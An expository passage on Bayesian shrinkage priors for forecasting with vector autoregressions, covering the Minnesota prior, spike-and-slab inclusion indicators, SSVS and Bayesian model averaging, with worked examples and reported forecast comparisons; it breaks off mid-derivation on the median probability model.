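# Bayesian shrinkage priors for sparse forecasting models: from inclusion indicators to the horseshoe

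## Why forecasting models with many coefficients need a prior

A vector autoregression (VAR) is a statistical model that predicts each of several time series from the recent past of all of them. Economists use VARs to forecast variables such as output, inflation and interest rates, and *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Karlsson, 2012) describes the VAR as the baseline model for economic forecasting. VARs became popular after the economist Christopher Sims argued in 1980 that the large economic models of the day rested on "incredible" theoretical restrictions. A VAR drops those restrictions and estimates nearly everything from the data. As a result, it has a very large number of coefficients, often too many to estimate reliably from a few decades of quarterly data.

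Bayesian forecasters handle the excess coefficients by adding a prior, a probability distribution for the coefficients that is chosen before estimation and puts most of its weight near zero or another simple value. The prior pulls the estimated coefficients towards that value, which is called shrinkage and reduces estimation error. Much recent work uses one of two kinds of prior. One gives each coefficient a binary indicator that keeps it in the model or drops it. The other, of which the horseshoe prior is a leading example, pulls each coefficient towards zero by its own amount. Neither kind easily outperforms a much older prior from around 1980.

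### A model with 1,764 coefficients

Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, work with a typical data set: 21 quarterly series for the US economy, running from the end of 1959 to the start of 2020. Take a VAR with four lags, so that the forecast for each series uses the last four quarters of all 21. If y₁ is GDP growth, y₂ to y₂₁ are the other series and t counts quarters, the equation for GDP growth is

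y₁(t) = c + β₁·y₁(t−1) + β₂·y₂(t−1) + … + β₂₁·y₂₁(t−1) + β₂₂·y₁(t−2) + … + β₈₄·y₂₁(t−4) + ε(t)

where c is a constant, ε(t) is the error, and each β_j is a coefficient to estimate. Four of the predictors are own lags, past values of GDP growth itself. The other 80 are cross lags, past values of the other series. That makes 84 coefficients in this equation, and there are 21 such equations, so the whole model has 1,764, leaving out the constants. The total grows with the square of the number of series, as Miranda-Agrippino and Ricco (2018) point out in *Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*: doubling the 21 series to 42 would raise it to 7,056.

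The data set holds 242 quarters. Each equation therefore has fewer than three observations for every coefficient.

### Why least squares fits noise

Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors in the sample. Adding a predictor almost always lowers that sum, even when the predictor is pure noise, because it almost always has some accidental correlation with the outcome. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives an example in which the outcome and all the predictors are independent random numbers, so the true share of variance explained (R²) is zero. The R² in the sample is typically about 0.5 with half as many predictors as observations, and it reaches 1 with as many predictors as observations. Since the R² in this setting is roughly the number of predictors divided by the number of observations, 84 useless predictors and 240 observations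 would give an R² of about 0.35.

The accidental correlations that least squares fits in the sample do not recur next quarter, so they make the forecast less accurate. Dicker (2011), in *Dense Signals, Linear Estimators, and Out-of-Sample Prediction for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, gives the exact size of this effect when the predictors are normally distributed and the observations independent. With K coefficients and T observations, estimation error adds K/(T−K−1) times the error variance to the expected squared forecast error. For K = 84 and T = 240 that is 84/155, or 0.54, so the expected squared error is about one and a half times what it would be if the true coefficients were known. With 100 observations, the added part would be 5.6 times the error variance.

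Dicker's formulas also imply that always forecasting the mean would be more accurate than least squares with all 84 predictors, unless the predictors truly explain more than about 35% of the variance of the series. Economic series are correlated over time and with each other, which violates Dicker's assumptions, so these figures show only the rough size of the problem for a VAR.

### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

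A Bayesian forecaster treats the unknown coefficients as random variables and starts from a prior distribution for them. The likelihood is the probability density of the observed data for given coefficients. Bayes' theorem combines it with the prior to give the posterior distribution, which describes what the coefficients may be once the data are in:

f(β | data) = f(data | β) · f(β) / f(data)

Here f stands for a probability density and β for all the unknowns together. The forecast is a distribution too. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, write this predictive distribution, for the next observation after T quarters, as an average over the posterior:

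f(y(T+1) | data) = ∫ f(y(T+1) | β, data) · f(β | data) dβ

Forecasters usually compute the average by simulation. They draw one set of coefficients from the posterior, use them to draw next quarter's value from the model, and repeat both steps thousands of times. The spread of the simulated values reflects both future random errors and the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients.

With a flat prior, which favours no value of any coefficient over another, the posterior centres on the least-squares estimate, as Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2012) note in *Prior Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, and the forecasts are as poor as those from least squares. To reduce overfitting and improve the forecasts, the prior has to favour some values over others.

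### Shrinking one coefficient

One coefficient β is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the data give an estimate b with standard error s, so that b is normally distributed around the true β with variance s². Let the prior for β be normal with mean 0 and variance v. Multiplying the two densities gives a posterior proportional to

exp{ −(b − β)²/(2s²) − β²/(2v) }

The terms in β² inside the braces add up to −½·β²·(1/s² + 1/v), and the term in β is β·b/s². An exponent of that form belongs to a normal distribution with variance 1/(1/s² + 1/v). Its mean is that variance times b/s², which simplifies to

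posterior mean = b · v/(v + s²)

The shrinkage factor κ = s²/(v + s²) is the fraction by which the estimate b moves toward zero, so the posterior mean is (1 − κ)·b. Shrinkage is heavy when the estimate is noisy (large s) or the prior is tight (small v).

If a coefficient estimate b = 0.30 has a standard error of 0.20 and the prior standard deviation is 0.10, then the prior variance is v = 0.01, the sampling variance is s² = 0.04, and the shrinkage factor is κ = 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. The posterior mean is therefore 0.06. With four times as much data, the standard error would fall to about 0.10 and κ to 0.5, so the same estimate would give a posterior mean of 0.15.

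Shrinkage helps because it greatly reduces variance while adding some bias. If the true coefficient is a draw from the prior, the expected squared error in the first case is 0.04 for b and 0.008 for the posterior mean. But the posterior mean has a larger expected squared error than b if the true coefficient is larger than about 0.245 in absolute value, and the formula applies the same κ to large and small estimates.

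The same arithmetic works for a whole equation. Dicker multiplies all the least-squares estimates by one common factor and finds that the best factor has the same form as v/(v + s²). It is the variance that the predictors truly explain, divided by the sum of that variance and the least-squares penalty. If the 84 predictors explain a third of the variance of GDP growth, the best factor is about 0.48, and it reduces the added forecast error from 0.54 times the error variance to 0.26 times. Forecasting the mean every time would add 0.5 times the error variance. Reaching 0.26 exactly requires knowing how much the predictors explain, but Dicker shows that using an estimate of it does nearly as well in large samples.

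In Dicker's setting, this gain does not depend on how the explanatory power is spread over the coefficients. A model is sparse if few of its coefficients differ from zero, and dense if many do, most of them small. Shrinking every coefficient by one common factor works equally well in both cases, so it cannot exploit sparsity. A prior that exploits sparsity has to shrink some coefficients much more than others, and economists disagree about how often that is worth doing.

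### The Minnesota prior

The traditional VAR prior also shrinks some coefficients more than others, according to a rule fixed in advance. Robert Litterman proposed it in a 1979 working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and forecasters call it the Minnesota prior. It assumes that an economic series' own past matters more than the past of other series, and that recent quarters matter more than distant ones.

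The prior for each coefficient is normal and independent of the others. Litterman's data were levels, such as the logarithm of GDP, which tend to stay near their last value. He therefore set the prior mean to 1 for the first own lag and to 0 for everything else, so that the prior on its own amounts to a random walk, in which next quarter's best forecast is this quarter's value. Where series enter as growth rates, forecasters commonly set every prior mean to 0. In the version that Gruber and Kastner use, the prior variance of a coefficient in the equation for series i is

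- a_own / r² for the own lag r quarters back
- (a_cross / r²) · (σ_i² / σ_k²) for lag r of another series k

with a_own larger than a_cross. Dividing by r² tightens the prior as the lag grows. The variances σ_i² and σ_k² come from simple regressions of each series on its own past, and their ratio corrects for units. If a forecaster re-expresses series k in units that make its numbers a hundred times larger, its coefficient must become a hundred times smaller, and the ratio makes the prior follow.

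Gruber and Kastner set a_own to 0.16 and a_cross to 0.004. The table applies the one-coefficient formula to those values, assuming that the estimate has a standard error of 0.10 and that the two series have the same error variance.

| Lag | Own lag: prior standard deviation | Own lag: share of estimate kept | Cross lag: prior standard deviation | Cross lag: share of estimate kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
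| 1 | 0.40 | 94% | 0.063 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.032 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 64% | 0.021 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.016 | 2% |

The coefficient on the first own lag barely changes, while the 20 coefficients on the fourth lag of other series shrink almost to zero. Karlsson reports that Litterman preferred a tighter prior on the own lags than in this example, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the first own lag and 0.04 at the first cross lag.

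The prior's weakness is that it shrinks every first cross lag equally once units are equal. If one of the 20 carries a strong signal and the other 19 carry none, the prior still cuts all 20 coefficients by 71%. Changing a_cross changes the shrinkage of the whole group. Many later versions estimate the two constants from the data, which helps, but shrinkage within the group stays uniform. Inclusion indicators and horseshoe-type priors relax this restriction.

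The prior has nonetheless done well in real use. Litterman began issuing monthly forecasts in 1980 from a VAR with six series. Karlsson summarises how it compared after five years with commercial forecasters that used much larger models. The VAR did best on output, investment and unemployment, but was among the worst on inflation and the Treasury bill rate.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters compare priors by the forecast errors they produce on data not used in estimation. For point forecasts, the usual measure is the mean squared forecast error, the average of (outcome − forecast)² over all forecasts. The point forecast that minimises its expected value is the mean of the predictive distribution.

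Unlike squared error, the log predictive score accounts for a forecast's uncertainty. It is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the value that occurred, and higher is better. Suppose two normal forecasts of inflation both centre on 2%, one with a standard deviation of 1 point and the other of 0.25. If inflation is 3%, the squared errors are identical, but the wide forecast scores −1.4 and the narrow one −7.5. If inflation is 2.1%, the narrow forecast scores higher, at 0.4 against −0.9. Scores add up over time, so a lead of 10 points over a whole evaluation period means that one model gave the observed sequence of outcomes about 22,000 times the density that the other did. Gruber and Kastner report every model's total as a difference from the Minnesota prior with four lags.

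Their evaluation uses an expanding window. They estimate each model on the quarters from 1959:Q4 to 1979:Q4, forecast 1980:Q1, and score the forecast. Then they add that quarter to the sample and repeat the process through 2020:Q1. The first window has only 81 quarters for 84 coefficients per equation, so least squares has no unique solution for it, but the posterior still exists under a proper prior. Economists call this a "pseudo" out-of-sample evaluation because it forecasts past quarters with data assembled later. Litterman, by contrast, published forecasts before the outcomes were known.

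Giannone and colleagues forecast US output, prices and the federal funds rate (the main US policy interest rate) from 1975 to 2008, using three VARs with 3, 7 and 22 series and five lags each. Their prior combined the Minnesota prior with two related ones, and they estimated its tightness from the data. Least squares forecasts became much worse when the model grew from 3 series to 7, and least squares could not estimate the 22-series model at all. With the prior, accuracy held up as the model grew, and for inflation it improved a good deal. The Bayesian forecasts beat least squares for every variable, both one quarter and one year ahead, on squared error and log score.

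For inflation, a rule that forecasts next year's rate as last year's had a lower squared error than the Bayesian models with 3 and 7 series, and only the 22-series model beat it. The tightness of the prior also mattered. When Giannone and colleagues replaced their estimated values with those from two common rules of thumb, squared errors rose by up to 40% under one rule and up to 65% under the other. Standard values from earlier research did better than either rule, raising squared errors by at most 20% in the two smaller models and by almost nothing in the largest. This suggests that a fairly wide range of settings improves on having no prior.

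## Binary inclusion indicators

With inclusion indicators, a forecaster can single out one useful cross lag among many, which the Minnesota prior does not allow. The indicator γ_j equals 1 if coefficient β_j is in the model and 0 if not. The indicators are unknown, so they also need a prior. In the simplest version, each one independently equals 1 with probability q, and Bayes' theorem combines q with the data to give a posterior inclusion probability for each coefficient.

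The indicator then determines the prior for the coefficient itself:

β_j ~ N(0, v) if γ_j = 1

β_j = 0 if γ_j = 0

The wide normal distribution with variance v is the slab, and the lump of probability at zero is the spike. Ishwaran, Kogalur and Rao (2010), in *spikeslab*, credit the name "spike and slab" to Mitchell and Beauchamp's 1988 article on variable selection in regression.

### Two meanings of "excluded"

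In 1993 Edward George and Robert McCulloch replaced the exact zero with a second normal distribution, N(0, v₀), whose variance v₀ is very small. They called the method stochastic search variable selection (SSVS). Under their prior no coefficient is exactly zero, and an indicator of 0 means that the coefficient is close to zero.

The choice of spike changes which coefficients a forecaster should expect to see excluded. George and McCulloch (1997), in *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection*, point out that an exact-zero spike selects coefficients by how well the data can distinguish them from zero, whatever their size. With enough data, any non-zero coefficient enters the model, however small. Under SSVS, "excluded" can instead mean too small to matter. The densities of the narrow and the wide normal cross at ±δ, where

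δ² = ln(v/v₀) / (1/v₀ − 1/v)

and between those two points the spike has the higher density. A forecaster can choose δ first and then pick variances that match it. George and McCulloch suggest dividing the largest change in the outcome that would not matter by the largest change that the predictor could plausibly make. If a forecaster of GDP growth does not care about 0.15 percentage points, and the predictor never moves by more than 5 points, δ is 0.03. A spike with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a slab with a standard deviation of 1 cross at almost exactly that value.

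An excluded predictor still contributes a little to an SSVS forecast. With a spike standard deviation of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.10, the shrinkage formula for one coefficient keeps 1% of the estimate. Narrowing the spike brings SSVS closer to the exact-zero prior, but Perrakis and Ntzoufras (2015), in *Stochastic Search Variable Selection (SSVS)*, warn that it also makes it harder for the simulation to move between models.

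### One coefficient with an indicator

Suppose the estimate is b = 0.2 with a standard error of s = 0.1, the spike is an exact zero, and q is 0.5. If the coefficient is zero, b is normal with mean 0 and variance s². If the coefficient comes from the slab, b has variance s² + v, because the coefficient itself varies with variance v and estimation error adds s². The Bayes factor for inclusion is the density of b in the second case divided by its density in the first:

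Bayes factor = √(s²/(s² + v)) · exp{ b²v / (2s²(s² + v)) }

The posterior odds of inclusion are the prior odds, q/(1 − q), times the Bayes factor. With q = 0.5, the posterior inclusion probability is therefore the Bayes factor divided by one plus the Bayes factor.

| Slab variance v | Square-root term | Exponential term | Bayes factor | Posterior inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.447 | 4.95 | 2.21 | 0.69 |
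| 1 | 0.100 | 7.24 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 7.39 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Every row has the same estimate, two standard errors from zero, but changing the slab moves the result from probable inclusion to near-certain exclusion. The exponential term measures how much better a non-zero coefficient fits, and it can never exceed exp{b²/(2s²)}, which is 7.39 here. The square-root term falls towards zero as v grows. A slab with a standard deviation of 10 spreads most of its probability between −20 and 20, leaving very little near 0.2. The density of the estimate is therefore 0.04 under the slab, compared with 0.54 if the coefficient is zero. As the slab becomes flat, the posterior inclusion probability tends to zero for any estimate.

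The effect of slab width on inclusion surprises people who are used to treating a flat prior as neutral. A flat prior reproduces least squares in a model without indicators, but once indicators are added, the slab's width affects whether a predictor is included. A forecaster who widens the slab to avoid taking a position therefore favors exclusion.

With a slab of sensible width, the indicator shrinks small estimates proportionally much more than large ones. Averaged over inclusion and exclusion, the posterior mean of β_j is the posterior inclusion probability times (1 − κ_j)·b, where κ_j is the slab's shrinkage factor. With v = 0.04, κ_j is 0.2. An estimate of 0.05 has an inclusion probability of 0.33, so the posterior mean is 26% of the estimate. The posterior mean is 55% of an estimate of 0.2, and 80% of an estimate of 0.5 because inclusion is practically certain.

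The small estimate still has a one-in-three chance of inclusion. Even an estimate of exactly zero would have an inclusion probability of 0.31, because a slab with a standard deviation of 0.2 contains many values that are hard to tell from zero when the standard error is 0.1.

### Drawing the indicators by simulation

The 84 coefficients in one equation of Gruber and Kastner's VAR allow 2⁸⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁵, combinations of indicators. George and McCulloch put the limit for evaluating every combination at about 25 predictors. Beyond that they use a Gibbs sampler, a simulation method that draws each block of unknowns in turn, given the latest values of the rest. For a single equation, SSVS repeats three steps:

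1. Draw all the coefficients from a joint normal distribution, given the indicators and the error variance. The prior variance of β_j is v if γ_j = 1 and v₀ if γ_j = 0, so this step shrinks the currently excluded coefficients almost to zero and leaves the others nearly free.
2. Draw the error variance, given the coefficients.
3. Draw each indicator, given its own coefficient. The probability that γ_j = 1 is q·N(β_j; 0, v) / [q·N(β_j; 0, v) + (1 − q)·N(β_j; 0, v₀)], where N(β_j; 0, v) is the density at β_j of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v.

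The share of draws with γ_j = 1 estimates the posterior inclusion probability of predictor j. Each draw specifies a complete forecasting model, so a forecast that uses all the draws averages over models.

In the third step, the data affect the indicator only through the value of β_j drawn in the first step. With a spike standard deviation of 0.01, a slab standard deviation of 1 and q = 0.5, the probability of inclusion is 0.016 if the current draw of β_j is 0.01, 0.47 if it is 0.03, and 0.9996 if it is 0.05. The draws of an excluded coefficient stay within a few hundredths of zero, so it is rarely included again. George and McCulloch advise keeping v/v₀ at or below 10,000, the value in this example, to avoid serious trouble of this kind.

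The problem is worst with an exact-zero spike. Once γ_j is 0, β_j is exactly 0, and the slab assigns probability zero to that value, so the third step can never return γ_j to 1 and the sampler gets stuck. George and McCulloch describe a remedy that the econometrician John Geweke proposed in 1996, which is to draw γ_j and β_j together, given all the other coefficients. The draw of γ_j uses the Bayes factor of the one-coefficient example, with b and s taken from a regression on predictor j of whatever the other predictors leave unexplained. This works, but takes more computing time per round.

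### SSVS in a vector autoregression

George, Sun and Ni (2008), in *Bayesian stochastic search for VAR model restrictions*, brought SSVS to VARs by giving every coefficient in every equation its own indicator. Past interest rates can then enter the inflation equation but not the unemployment equation. Korobilis (2008), in *Forecasting in vector autoregressions with many predictors*, contrasts this with earlier selection methods for several outcomes, which put a predictor in all equations or none.

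George and colleagues also placed indicators on the relationships between the errors of different equations. They wrote the inverse of the error covariance matrix as the product of a triangular matrix and its transpose, and used an indicator to choose between a narrow and a wide normal prior for each off-diagonal element of the triangular matrix. The diagonal elements are always included, because the covariance matrix would otherwise be invalid. The sampler needs extra steps for the triangular matrix, but otherwise works as it does for one equation.

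A VAR has too many coefficients for a forecaster to choose a threshold δ for each. George and colleagues therefore use the data to set the widths of the spike and slab, in what they call a "default semi-automatic approach". They estimate the VAR without restrictions, then set the spike's standard deviation to c₀·s_j and the slab's to c₁·s_j, where s_j is the standard error of coefficient j. A common choice is c₀ = 0.1 and c₁ = 10.

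For a single coefficient, the posterior inclusion probability depends only on the ratio b/s_j, because both widths scale with the standard error. With q = 0.5, it reaches one half when the estimate is 2.17 standard errors from zero, close to the conventional 1.96 cut-off for statistical significance. A coefficient that is truly zero will pass that mark in about 3% of samples, however long the sample is. The crossing point δ is about 0.3 standard errors, so it shrinks as data accumulate. Exclusion therefore no longer means that the coefficient is too small to matter, only that the data cannot distinguish it from zero.

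Other constants change what "excluded" means. Perrakis and Ntzoufras report that two settings from George and McCulloch's 1993 work usually perform well, the pair above and one that makes the spike as wide as the standard error and the slab five times as wide as the spike. With the second setting, an "excluded" coefficient keeps half of its estimate.

The approach is awkward because its prior depends on the same data as the likelihood, so it is not strictly a prior. It also needs standard errors from an unrestricted VAR, which least squares cannot supply when an equation has more coefficients than observations. Jochmann, Koop and Strachan (2008), in *Bayesian forecasting using stochastic search variable selection in a VAR*, mention a preliminary simulation with a vague prior as an alternative.

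Jochmann and colleagues tested the method on quarterly US unemployment, inflation and the three-month Treasury bill rate from 1953 to 2006. They used four lags, c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 10 and q = 0.5. They re-estimated the models each quarter from the end of 1974 and forecast one, four and eight quarters ahead. One version of the model also allowed structural breaks, dates at which all the coefficients and error variances may change. The table gives the mean squared forecast errors.

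| Quarters ahead | Series | VAR without selection | VAR with SSVS | VAR with SSVS and breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unemployment | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.113 |
| 1 | Interest rate | 1.005 | 0.975 | 1.077 |
| 1 | Inflation | 0.112 | 0.106 | 0.126 |
| 4 | Unemployment | 0.620 | 0.484 | 1.343 |
| 4 | Interest rate | 4.197 | 3.745 | 7.483 |
| 4 | Inflation | 1.777 | 1.799 | 2.196 |
| 8 | Unemployment | 1.469 | 1.331 | 1.248 |
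| 8 | Interest rate | 8.232 | 8.152 | 12.984 |
| 8 | Inflation | 3.286 | 4.410 | 5.286 |

SSVS reduced the squared error for unemployment by 17% one quarter ahead and 22% four quarters ahead. It made little difference to the error for the interest rate at one and eight quarters, and it raised the error for inflation eight quarters ahead by a third. The log predictive score was higher with SSVS at every horizon. The comparison somewhat favors SSVS, because the model without selection is the same VAR with every indicator fixed at 1. All its coefficients therefore have the very wide slab as their prior, which makes it nearly a least-squares VAR. The test shows that SSVS is better than having almost no shrinkage in a small model, but it did not compare SSVS with a Minnesota prior.

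Allowing for breaks made forecasts worse in almost every row, even though the model with breaks fitted the full sample best. That model had one break in the second half of the 1960s and another in the mid-1980s, and after each it re-estimated every parameter from later data only. Jochmann and colleagues found that most of the change was in the error variances and little in the coefficients. The model therefore discarded decades of data that were still informative about the coefficients, and SSVS could not make up for that loss.

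### Multiplying each coefficient by its indicator

Korobilis (2011), in *VAR forecasting using Bayesian variable selection*, uses a different construction, taken from the statisticians Kuo and Mallick. He keeps the prior for β_j the same whether γ_j is 0 or 1, and puts the product γ_j·β_j into the equation. If that prior is normal with variance v, the product has the exact-zero spike-and-slab prior. But the sampler keeps a value of β_j even when γ_j is 0. The predictor then drops out of the equation, so the data carry no information about β_j, and the sampler draws it from its prior.

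To decide whether to bring a coefficient back in, the sampler compares how well the model fits with the current β_j and with zero. If β_j has just been drawn from the prior, the coefficient is unlikely to return unless the draw happens to fit well. In the one-coefficient example, only values between 0 and 0.4 fit better than zero, and a prior with a variance of 9 produces one about 5% of the time. Wide priors therefore slow the sampler as well as lowering the inclusion probability. Korobilis writes that selection is impossible in practice with a prior variance of 100 or more, and cites Kuo and Mallick's recommended range of 0.25 to 25.

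The advantage of the indicators is flexibility. They add one step to the forecaster's existing sampler and allow any prior for β_j, including a Minnesota prior. The method also extends to VARs whose coefficients drift over time, where the usual SSVS prior would apply only to the coefficients' starting values. Korobilis concedes that SSVS runs much faster where both methods apply.

Korobilis tested selection on three quarterly UK series from 1971 to 2008: unemployment relative to its trend, inflation and the Treasury bill rate. The three-variable VARs have four lags and a constant, for a total of 39 coefficients. The constants always stay in, and each of the other 36 coefficients has a prior inclusion probability of 0.8. He forecast up to four quarters ahead with an expanding window, from the end of 1989 to the end of 2008, and compared each model with and without indicators. The table shows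 root mean squared errors four quarters ahead, divided by those of a random walk, so a value below 1 means the model was more accurate than the random walk.

| Model | Unemployment: without → with selection | Inflation: without → with selection | Interest rate: without → with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 series, wide normal prior (variance 9) | 0.82 → 0.79 | 1.44 → 1.42 | 1.49 → 1.43 |
| 3 series, Minnesota prior | 0.82 → 0.81 | 1.37 → 1.32 | 1.46 → 1.40 |
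| 3 series, drifting coefficients | 0.70 → 0.73 | 1.03 → 1.03 | 1.31 → 1.28 |
| 13 series, Minnesota prior | 1.05 → 0.83 | 1.83 → 1.72 | 1.03 → 1.02 |

Selection helped by 1% to 4% in the small models with constant coefficients. It changed the ratios by at most 0.01 one quarter ahead. It worsened the unemployment forecasts of the drifting-coefficient model, the most accurate of the small models. The only large gain was in the 13-series model, where the unemployment error fell by about a fifth. That model did badly without selection, and Korobilis acknowledges that he had not set the tightness of its Minnesota prior optimally, though he found the improvement across a wide range of settings. Selection seems to help most where the existing shrinkage is too weak.

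The 13-series model also uses a simpler kind of selection, in which a single indicator includes a predictor in every equation or in none. In Korobilis's example of 15 series with four lags, this reduces the number of possible models from 2⁹⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰.

In all six models that Korobilis estimated, the first own lag of each series and the first lag of the interest rate in the inflation equation had inclusion probabilities of at least 0.95. The probabilities of other coefficients varied greatly with the prior. For the interest rate two quarters back in the unemployment equation, the probability was 0.08 with the wide normal prior and 0.53 with the Minnesota prior. The Minnesota prior already holds that coefficient near zero, so the model fits equally well whether the indicator is 0 or 1, and the sampler draws the indicator more or less from its prior of 0.8. A coefficient can therefore have a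 posterior inclusion probability of one half even if removing it would not worsen the fit.

### Setting the inclusion probability

The usual default is q = 0.5 for every coefficient, which makes all possible models equally likely beforehand but strongly favors models that include about half the coefficients. With 84 coefficients, it implies that about 42 belong in the equation, give or take 9, and the prior probability that 10 or fewer belong is below one in a trillion. This makes it a poor choice for a forecaster who suspects that the equation is sparse, and Korobilis (2008) recommends values below 0.5 for this reason.

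He later chose q = 0.8 for the three-variable VARs, which instead favors inclusion, arguing that even 0.5 would probably exclude too many coefficients in such small models. The higher q also offsets the wide slab. For the estimate two standard errors from zero in the earlier example, a slab variance of 9 gives a posterior inclusion probability of 0.20 with q = 0.5 and 0.50 with q = 0.8. A value of q from one study is therefore hard to interpret without the slab used with it.

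Korobilis also tried values of q from 0.3 to 0.8 in the VAR with drifting coefficients, for direct forecasts four quarters ahead. The best value, 0.7, reduced errors relative to no selection by 4% for unemployment, 8% for inflation and 1% for the interest rate. With q = 0.3, errors were 5% higher than without selection for unemployment and 3% higher for the interest rate, but still 7% lower for inflation. A forecaster working in real time could not have picked 0.7 this way, because the comparison uses the outcomes being forecast.

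For larger VARs, Korobilis adapts an idea from the Minnesota prior. He sets the prior inclusion probability q to 0.5 for own lags and to 1/(r + 1) for lag r of the other series, so q for the other series falls from 0.5 at the first lag to 0.2 at the fourth. In an equation with 84 coefficients, the prior mean number of included coefficients would be about 28. The Minnesota prior shrinks distant cross lags by a fixed amount, whereas this rule makes them less likely to enter the model, so a distant lag with a strong signal can still enter almost unshrunk.

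The remaining option is to treat q as unknown and estimate it. The forecaster gives q a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters A and B. If k of K coefficients are currently in the model, the sampler takes one extra step in each round, drawing q from a beta distribution with parameters A + k and B + K − k. With A = B = 1, every value of q is equally likely beforehand, and so is every model size from 0 to K. The prior probability that 10 or fewer of 84 coefficients are in the model rises from almost nothing to 13%.

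Estimating q also makes each coefficient's inclusion probability depend on how many others are in the model. If 5 of the other 83 coefficients are in, the prior inclusion probability of the remaining one is 6/85, or 0.07. With a slab variance of 0.04, an estimate two standard errors from zero then has a posterior inclusion probability of 0.14. If 42 of the other 83 are in, that probability is 0.69. This dependence is sensible when searching through many predictors, because about four of 84 useless ones will have estimates at least two standard errors from zero by chance.

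None of these rules determines which predictors should have a higher q. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, address this by having a language model rate each predictor's importance from 1 to 5, and they let the data reduce the ratings' influence to zero. They tested the method on simulated data and kidney-injury records, not on economic forecasts. They require that the language model has not seen the data, which would be hard to guarantee for published economic series.

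## Averaging forecasts over models

Each pattern of zeros and ones in the indicators γ₁, …, γ_K specifies which predictors enter the equation, so each pattern defines a separate forecasting model. Few samples are long enough to identify one model as clearly best. Bayesian model averaging therefore averages the forecasts of all the models, weighting each by its posterior probability.

### Model weights

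Let m stand for one pattern of indicators and P(m) for its prior probability. Bayes' theorem gives the weight

w_m = f(data | m) · P(m) / Σ_k f(data | k) · P(k)

where the sum runs over all the models. The term f(data | m) is the marginal likelihood, the density that model m assigned to the data before seeing any of them. It averages the ordinary likelihood over the model's prior for its coefficients:

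f(data | m) = ∫ f(data | β, m) · f(β | m) dβ

The averaged forecast is then

f(y(T+1) | data) = Σ_m w_m · f(y(T+1) | data, m)

and its mean is the same weighted average of the models' point forecasts. The models need not differ only in their predictors, since the formula works equally well for weighting a sparse prior against a dense one.

The marginal likelihood also measures past forecasting performance. The density of a whole sample is the density of the first quarter, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Its logarithm is therefore the sum of the model's log predictive scores from forecasting each quarter using the ones before it, starting from the prior alone. If two models have equal prior probabilities, the one with the higher total gets the larger weight. A model with a wide slab has a low total because its early forecasts spread over implausible values and score badly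 until there are enough data to estimate the coefficient precisely.

A completely flat slab makes the model weights meaningless. Its density does not integrate to 1, so its height is an arbitrary constant, and Karlsson notes that this constant carries over into the marginal likelihood. A flat prior is harmless for a parameter in every model, such as the error variance, because the constant cancels.

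*Variable Fusion and Selection via a Spike-and-Slab Approach with Nonlocal Priors* (Miyake, Okazaki and Kawano, 2026) reviews how model weights change with the sample size T when the set of predictors is fixed. The weight of a model that omits a useful predictor falls exponentially with T. With an ordinary normal slab, the weight of a model that adds r useless predictors to the right ones falls only in proportion to T^(−r/2). Increasing the sample from 100 quarters to 400 just halves the weight of a model with one useless predictor, so the average always includes some oversized models in samples of the length economists have.

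### Why averaging shrinks

In the earlier one-coefficient example, with a slab variance of 0.04 and a posterior inclusion probability of 0.69, the averaged coefficient is 0.69 × 0.16 = 0.11. The slab alone cuts the estimate by 20%, from 0.2 to 0.16, and averaging brings the total reduction to 45%.

The variance of the averaged forecast has two parts:

forecast variance = Σ_m w_m · V_m + Σ_m w_m · (μ_m − μ̄)²

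Here μ_m and V_m are the mean and variance of model m's forecast, and μ̄ is the averaged forecast. The first part is the average uncertainty within the models, and the second comes from differences between their mean forecasts.

In the example, the coefficient's posterior variance is 0.008 if the predictor is in the model. The within-model part of the coefficient's variance is 0.69 × 0.008 = 0.0055, and the between-model part is 0.69 × 0.31 × 0.16², which is also 0.0055. A forecaster who picks the larger model ignores the between-model part. This hardly matters for one predictor when the predictor and the error both have a variance of 1. With forty such independent predictors, however, the between-model part would add about 0.22 to the forecast variance, and leaving it out would make the forecaster overconfident.

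### Priors on model size

The weights also depend on P(m), and the default of q = 0.5 becomes more informative about model size as the number of candidates grows. With 130 candidates, it implies about 65 predictors, give or take 6, because it gives every model the same prior probability and there are about 10³⁸ models with 65 predictors but only about 286 million with 5.

A uniform prior on q gives each model size from 0 to 130 the same probability, 1/131, and penalizes adding a predictor. If 4 predictors are in the model, the prior odds on a particular fifth one are 5/126, so its Bayes factor must exceed 25 before inclusion is more likely than not. With a slab variance of four times the squared standard error, as in the example, the estimate must be about 3.2 standard errors from zero to reach that threshold. With q fixed at 0.5, an estimate about 1.4 standard errors from zero is enough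 to make inclusion more likely than not.

### Averaging, the most probable model and the median model

*Optimal Predictive Model Selection* (Barbieri and Berger, 2004) starts from the standard result that the averaged forecast has the lowest expected squared error under the posterior. The result is therefore only as reliable as the priors behind the model weights. Given this result, there is no reason to select one model for a single forecast. Selection makes sense when an outside constraint requires one fixed equation for repeated use, and the best single model is then the one whose forecasts are closest to the averaged forecasts.

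When there are only two candidate models, the one with the higher posterior probability is the best single model for forecasting. With three or more, Barbieri and Berger show that the models' probabilities alone do not determine which is best. They set out to find conditions under which the most probable model forecasts best, but to their surprise every theorem they could prove favored the median probability model, which keeps each predictor whose posterior inclusion probability is at least one half.

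The reason is easy to see when the predictors are uncorrelated and each coefficient has the same posterior mean in every model that includes it. Let p_j be the posterior inclusion probability of predictor j. The expected squared error of a single model then exceeds that of the average by

Σ_j c_j · (γ_j − p_j)²

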